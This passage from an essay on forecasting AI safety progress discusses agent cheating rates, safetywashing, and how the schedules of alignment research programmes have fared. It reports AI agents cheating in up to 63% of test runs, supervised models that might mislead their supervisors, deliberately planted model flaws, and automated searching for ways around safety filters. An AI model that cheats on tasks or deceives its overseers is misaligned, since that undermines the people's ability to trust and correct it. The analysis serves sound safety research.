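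If the score is the share of runs without cheating, the models range from 37.2% to 99.2%. That is a gap of 5.3 in log-odds, slightly more than the distance from 5% to 90% on an ordinary benchmark. A forecaster who followed only the best model would consider the problem nearly solved. But if the target is for every widely used model to cheat in less than 1% of runs, it won't be met until the slowest company gets there.

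Even 0.8% may be too high, depending on how people use the model. An agent that cheated on 0.8% of a million daily tasks would cheat 8,000 times a day. The real rate is probably lower if the scenarios give agents unusually good opportunities to cheat. The tracker is too new to have a history, so it gives a starting point for a forecast but no rate of progress.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

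A safety score can also rise quickly for reasons that have little to do with safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks. They scored each model's general capability using ordinary benchmarks, then measured how strongly those scores correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was high for many of the safety benchmarks.

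Tests of truthfulness and of moral knowledge were among those that mostly measured capability. A model that knows more facts will, for example, repeat fewer popular misconceptions. Resistance to sycophancy did not improve with capability in the same way, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

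The study compared models with one another, so it doesn't directly show how scores change over time. It also predates reasoning models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with them. Companies now train models specifically against some of these failures, which could have weakened the correlations. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rates of three leading models ranged from 0.8% to 8.0%, which suggests that models of similar capability can behave quite differently.

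Still, the distinction gives forecasters a practical first step. If a safety benchmark has a strong correlation with capability, they can use the two-step method, and forecast general capability first. Suppose that each point on a capability index adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a truthfulness score, and that the index rises by 15 points a year. Going from 50% to 90% would then take

2.20 ÷ (0.1 × 15) = 1.5 years.

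Forecasters can use the long record of capability progress to predict scores on the benchmark, though that record has structural breaks. But the forecast only predicts when models will know enough to pass the test, so it would be the same even if safety researchers achieved nothing in the meantime.

If a safety benchmark correlates only weakly with capability, capability trends can't be used to forecast it, and it needs its own history of scores. CIFAR-10 robustness has such a history, but forecasts based on it gave dates that were years too early. Most of the other benchmarks have only a few scores from the past two or three years, often from tests that have since changed. As Ren and colleagues point out, a weak correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a badly designed test that produces almost random scores would be unrelated to capability too.

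### The case for a flawed score

Rando and colleagues give a good reason for forecasters to keep using safety scores. They think small, precisely defined problems are the best way to advance scientific understanding, because researchers can compare methods and tell whether anything is improving. If the field can't solve these problems, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. Rando and colleagues don't want everyone to work on precisely defined problems, though, and they also see value in demonstrating real dangers that nobody can measure exactly.

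The CIFAR-10 record supports using common tests. Without one, researchers would probably still believe scores that were 30 points too high. They also wouldn't have seen so clearly that progress was slowing, or had much reason to ask how well people do on the same images. The usual objection to common tests is that developers will aim for the score instead of the goal. Because that risk is real, RobustBench encourages outsiders to design new tests for the top-ranked models.

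A flawed score can also rule out dates that are too early. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because someone could alter a picture in many other ways. If the forecast for CIFAR-10 is 2040, the forecast for image classifiers that withstand every kind of alteration should be no earlier, though the score can't show how much later it should be.

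## How have the schedules of alignment research programmes held up?

Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has no score to extrapolate. Its programmes have lists of open problems, and a few have dates. These six are among the best known:

| Programme | Goal | Date given | Early result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people | Mid-2027 | Weak models could partly supervise strong ones (2023) | Closed in May 2024 |
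| Anthropic's interpretability team | Reliably detect most problems in a model by looking inside it | 2027 | Over 30 million concepts found in one model | Changed priorities during 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Reverse-engineer neural networks | None | Concepts found inside several models | Changed goal during 2025 |
| MIRI's 2014 agenda | Work out the theory of reliably aligned agents | None | One of six topics largely answered (2016) | Put policy work first from 2024 |
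| Alignment Research Center | Train models to report what they know | None | Many partial proposals (2022) | Changed approach in 2022 |
| John Wentworth's "The Plan" | Understand agency, then build AI that learns human values | Before AI becomes dangerous | Theorems about abstraction | Continued, with yearly updates |

None of the six programmes has finished or missed a deadline. OpenAI closed its team three years before its target date. Anthropic's target of "by 2027" could mean the first or the last day of that year, and neither has arrived yet.

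Six programmes is a very small sample, and most of the evidence comes from the people who ran them. All six published their plans and attracted attention, so the sample excludes teams that gave up before publishing anything. The real rate of abandonment is probably higher.

### MIRI after one topic out of six

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, offers the clearest test of the linear rule because its agenda listed topics that can be counted. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out six at the end of 2014. Four concerned how an ideal agent would model a world that contains it, make decisions, reason about mathematical facts it can't yet prove, and trust a successor smarter than itself. The other two concerned how to keep an agent open to correction and how to specify what people value.

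In September 2016, MIRI researchers led by Scott Garrabrant published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as market prices and guarantees that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use, but as theory it answered much of one topic. Counting that topic as solved after 1.75 years, the linear rule gives

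1.75 ÷ (1/6) = 10.5 years in total,

with a finish in the middle of 2025.

By then the list had already grown, because MIRI had published a second agenda two months earlier, with eight topics about systems built by machine learning. One topic out of the combined 14 is 7%, which moves the projected finish to 2039. Some of the eight overlapped with the original six, so the fairest count would give a date between 2039 and the one projected from the original six alone.

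Neither date was useful. Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to design an agent that would accept being switched off, but found faults in every version. Logical induction was a real advance, but it did little for the two topics about correction and human values. MIRI started new, mostly unpublished research directions in 2017, and Soares reported at the end of 2020 that they had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI announced it would prioritize policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

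The list of problems grew even faster at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In December 2021 ARC asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. It wanted a method for which nobody could invent a counterexample, even a far-fetched one. A contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded prizes to 32, but none was a full solution. By November, ARC was working on heuristic arguments, a way to explain why a model behaves as it does without a strict proof. This required a theory of such arguments and then a way to produce them for real networks, so one problem had become several large ones. A count of solved problems would have stayed at zero throughout, although ARC understood the original question much better by the end of the year.

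### Superalignment's four years

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by July 2027, using 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale to solve the remaining problems.

OpenAI defined success more carefully than most. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. But the list of sub-problems was open from the start, because OpenAI expected to add "entirely new research areas" as it learned more.

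Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave intermediate dates in an interview with Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*:

| Date | What Leike wanted to have by then |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Techniques good enough to align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering |
| Mid-2026 | The automated researcher mostly done |
| Mid-2027 | A way to align superintelligence |

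Leike got these dates by working backwards from the deadline. He chose four years because it was ambitious but seemed achievable, and because the results would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. He didn't use past rates of progress to set the schedule. It also depended on other people's work, since the automated researcher needed a capable enough model, and the team had found that GPT-4 wasn't smart enough to help much. Leike said that if models improved slowly, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

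The team's main early result came in December 2023. People will eventually have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Nobody can test this yet, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. GPT-4 did better than its supervisor, and on language tasks it came close to GPT-3.5's level when the researchers also rewarded it for sticking with its own confident answers.

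They measured success as a share of the gap between the weak model and GPT-4 trained on correct answers:

share recovered = (GPT-4 with weak supervisor − weak supervisor) ÷ (GPT-4 with correct answers − weak supervisor).

The share recovered was nearly 80% in the best language experiments. Plain training recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies align models. A forecaster who treated these figures as the fraction of the programme completed after five months would have expected it to finish either within two months or near the end of 2027.

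Both dates would have been meaningless, because the share measures success on an imitation of the problem. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes the set-up as a simple analogy, and the abstract of the paper of the same name states that plain training is still far from recovering everything a strong model can do. The experiment also left out what may be the hardest part, a strong model that knows it is being supervised and tries to mislead its supervisor.

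OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year schedule, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. About 25 members remained. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to the promised computing power. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it at the end.

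Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted to raise the level of safety work, and described an approach that relied more on testing current models than on theory about future ones. A disagreement over research strategy may therefore have played some part. But both Leike and Kahn's sources describe a failure of resources and management, and the team closed more than a year before Leike's first milestone, so its closure is almost no evidence about whether four years would have been enough.

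Leike moved to Anthropic, where some of the work continued. In August 2026, two years after his old programme closed, Anthropic published the study in which AI agents reduced ten measurable failures in small models. Under his old schedule, the automated researcher would have been mostly done at about that time. Those agents were far from the system Leike had described in 2023, which would also work out what to study, but his date for automating the more routine research looks fairly good.

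### Anthropic's target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI and reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

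The two targets sound alike, so the difference in dates must come from how strictly one interprets "reliably" and "most". Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so nobody can work out what share a method detects. Researchers can partly get around this by planting a known flaw. Anthropic had one team train a flaw into a model and asked others to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But finding one planted flaw is only weak evidence that the same methods would find flaws nobody expects.

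The essay also contains figures that look like a completion fraction. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more. That is about 3%, and Anthropic had started on language models in 2021, so the linear rule gives

4 ÷ 0.03 = 133 years.

Amodei expected a far earlier date because the methods were improving fast. He wrote that a year before, researchers could not identify millions of concepts in a model or trace how it reasoned. He conceded that even a complete list of concepts would not by itself make models safer.

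By December 2026 the team had changed course to concentrate on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It did so partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going well. The other reason was demand for practical interpretability work. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable check, and Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved.

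Money and staff don't seem to have been the constraint at Anthropic. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from developing models to projects that include alignment, at least four times as many people as Superalignment had when it closed. A forecast based on the pace of Anthropic's alignment research up to November 2026 would not account for this move, just as a 2023 forecast for Superalignment would not have accounted for its lack of computing power.

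The 2027 goal may still be achievable. Catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention is close to what Amodei asked for, and Anthropic already uses the new tools in its monitoring. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence, so the goal was still unmet in early December.

### Smaller goals with firm dates

Anthropic also publishes safety goals that run for months instead of years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of each goal after the company completes or changes it, which is rare and makes the outcomes much easier to check:

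| Goal | Set | Target in 2026–27 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | February 2026 | 1 April | Finished 29 March |
| Choose and start long-term security projects | February 2026 | 1 April | Done by 2 April |
| List what a highly isolated network would need | April 2026 | 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | April 2026 | 30 September | Done |
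| Find ways around safety filters as well as outside testers do | February 2026 | 1 January | Finished 6 October |
| Check training data and assess models against Claude's constitution | February 2026 | 1 October | Retired 19 October |

These dates have held up much better than those of the big programmes. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in the goal about safety filters, because it was a research problem, but finished it 87 days early. It tested its new automated system on eight questions that it had set for outside testers, each against three generations of filters. The system did better than the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It needed a day or two for work that had taken people weeks or months. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

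The clearest delay was to the isolated network, whose first stage was due in 43 days and took 181. Anthropic also gave less attention to physical security than it had planned. It said it moved the date because it wanted to use the same resources for broader security improvements and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it was planning to put some systems in isolated environments soon, so the doubt may have been premature.

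The retired goal was the only one about alignment. Anthropic had kept Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, up to date, and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. But it had tested its own arguments for the models' safety less thoroughly than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing its other reviews had missed.

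The goal of "thoroughly" testing a safety argument differs from the others mainly because it has no clear point of completion. The others can be judged by whether a report exists or who won a contest against outside testers. The goals Anthropic met were close to work it already knew how to do, so their record can't be extended to a problem such as aligning superintelligence. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met its goals.

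One remaining goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but even this list has grown. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company added two areas in October, the physical security of data centres and the security of computing platforms.

### Completion competes with abandonment

A research programme can lose its people, money or reason to continue before it succeeds, so an estimate of how long it will take applies only if it finishes. This is less of a problem for benchmarks, whose questions stay available even if nobody tries them for years.

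Suppose that each year a programme has a 5% chance of being completed and a 20% chance of being dropped. This gives:

| Years since the start | Completed | Dropped | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 4 | 14% | 55% | 32% |
| 10 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| Eventually | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The bottom row follows from dividing the chance of completion by the chance of ending either way:

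0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

Only one programme in five is ever completed. Someone who ignored the risk of programmes being dropped would expect 40% to be complete after ten years, twice the real figure. Survey respondents are usually asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance of success, but no such year exists here because the chance never rises above 20%.

A forecaster who looked only at completed programmes would underestimate how long such work takes. In this example, completed programmes take four years on average, because only the quick ones finish before someone drops them. If nobody ever dropped a programme, the average would be 20 years.

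The goal can outlive the programme, as Superalignment's did. If half of all dropped programmes have a successor with the same goal and the same odds, the chance q that someone eventually succeeds satisfies

q = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 × q,

which gives q = 1/3. If every dropped programme has a successor that starts at once, success is certain in the end, with an average wait of 20 years. A funder deciding whether to back one team wants the 20%, while someone asking when the problem will be solved needs to know about successors too.

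The 20% yearly chance of being dropped is realistic. The six programmes in the first table ran for a total of roughly 20 years under their original plans, and five closed or changed their goal or approach, about one per four programme-years. None was completed. Even if the yearly chance of completion were 14%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no completions in 20 programme-years, so the record is too short to distinguish a yearly completion chance of 5% from one of 1% or 10%.

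It also matters why a programme ended. MIRI's post-2017 research stopped because its methods failed, which is evidence that the problem is hard. If a programme stops because a company withdrew resources, as Superalignment did, forecasters should treat its record as cut short. Superalignment's record shows only that ten months weren't enough. Counting it as a scientific failure would make alignment look harder than the evidence implies, but leaving it out would hide a risk to similar programmes. It is best to estimate the chance that a programme's methods fail separately from the chance that it loses its resources, though with so few cases both estimates will be poor.

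### Can insiders judge the fraction done?

Researchers who have worked on alignment for years disagree enormously about how far they have come. In 2023 Leike told Filan that the problem seemed very tractable and that he had become much more optimistic over the previous two years. About six months later, MIRI's leaders announced that they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Leike himself pointed out how much experts disagreed about the problem's difficulty, and he worried most about not knowing how well systems are really aligned.

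Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, ran a more controlled test of a simpler kind of judgement. They used 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that human experts would agree with the experts' labels 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so experts share some sense of what good research looks like. If every pair has a right answer and two experts make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. They may be less accurate if they share misconceptions.

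Choosing between two proposals is much easier than estimating what fraction of an agenda is complete, because the proposals can be compared directly, while the fraction depends on problems that nobody has discovered yet. Researchers also have reasons to be optimistic about their own agenda, as students were about their theses, and funders seldom reward a low estimate of progress.

In August, the best AI model matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. This is weak evidence of skill, because coin flips would score between 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20, and the best score among several models is likely to be partly luck. A rerun supports this reading, with two newer models scoring near 50% and one scoring lower (Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026). These models were much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but there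 is no sign that this made them better at judging research.

### Does automated research make the past irrelevant?

The argument for ignoring past schedules is that people did nearly all the work they covered. Leike explained in 2023 that a company can add AI researchers by buying more chips, which is far quicker than hiring. He also expected automation to help alignment more than capability research, because fewer people worked on alignment. Anthropic's automated search for ways around its safety filters shows how large the gain from automation can be on a task with a clear score.

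Leike divided alignment work into two parts. One is ordinary machine learning, such as writing and running experiments. The other is deciding which experiments to run, what the results mean and where to go next, and he wanted his team to concentrate on automating that. The distinction matters because whatever people still do by hand limits the total speed. If people keep a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times as fast, the time needed is

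h + (1 − h) ÷ s

of what it was before. Leike hoped to automate 99% or even 99.9% of tasks. With 99% automated and very fast AI, research would go up to 100 times as fast. But if choosing and judging take up a fifth of the work and stay with people, the limit is five times. An agenda that would have taken ten years would then take 2.8 years if AI does everything else ten times as fast, and never less than two however fast it gets.

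Even two years may be optimistic. Ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results for people to check, so people's share of the work could grow. OpenAI's criterion for completing Superalignment also required convincing other researchers, who would need time to read and argue about the evidence.

AI could take over the judging from people. Leike has long argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and scores on many benchmarks stayed near chance until a new kind of model arrived. The *TASTE* results don't rule out a similar jump, but they show that none had happened on that test by November 2026, so forecasts that assume one depend on a break in the trend.

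Automation also affects both chances in the earlier example. If it raises the yearly chance of completion from 5% to 15% and leaves the chance of being dropped at 20%, the share of programmes completed rises from 20% to 43%. But faster progress in AI makes agendas obsolete sooner. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because new models behaved differently from old ones. If the chance of being dropped also triples, to 60%, the share completed stays at 20% and programmes end sooner.

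My best reading of the evidence would give past pace little weight for well-specified tasks and considerably more for open-ended agendas.

### When a changed agenda is progress

A team that discovers its approach won't work can be right to change its agenda, since pursuing the original goal would waste years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes this kind of case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and begun working directly on problems that matter for safety, using experiments to test whether its methods help. The change seems right given the team's report earlier that year that sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding features, did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests.

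Anthropic's team made a similar change about a year later, so the two groups may have independently found the same obstacle. But researchers at the two companies read each other's work and share many assumptions, so they could also have made the same mistake.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, says he thinks the schedules may have held up. He argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which would make the neurons hopeless to interpret. Cammarata attributes this mixing to ordinary design faults in the image model they studied. After routine improvements to the design, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also reports that most neurons in much larger models are now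 understandable.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons falls far short of understanding what a whole model will do. But if he is right, full understanding was closer than it seemed when the two teams moved away from that goal. The fraction completed would also have depended on the unit, at about 3% for Anthropic's count of features and well over half for Cammarata's count of neurons.

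If changed agendas count as progress, no programme can fail. Forecasters can guard against this by checking whether the new agenda still aims at the original goal. Anthropic's interpretability team does fairly well on this test, because better monitoring would serve the 2027 goal. MIRI's move into policy was a sensible response to its conclusions, but it left the 2014 problems unsolved, so a forecaster should count that agenda as dropped.

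Under its now-retired alignment goal, Anthropic ended routine checks that found nothing new, which was a reasonable response to evidence. It also tested the safety arguments less than planned, which was a shortfall. The company promised to publish more of its thinking about which alignment goals work best. Until it does, alignment is the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own.
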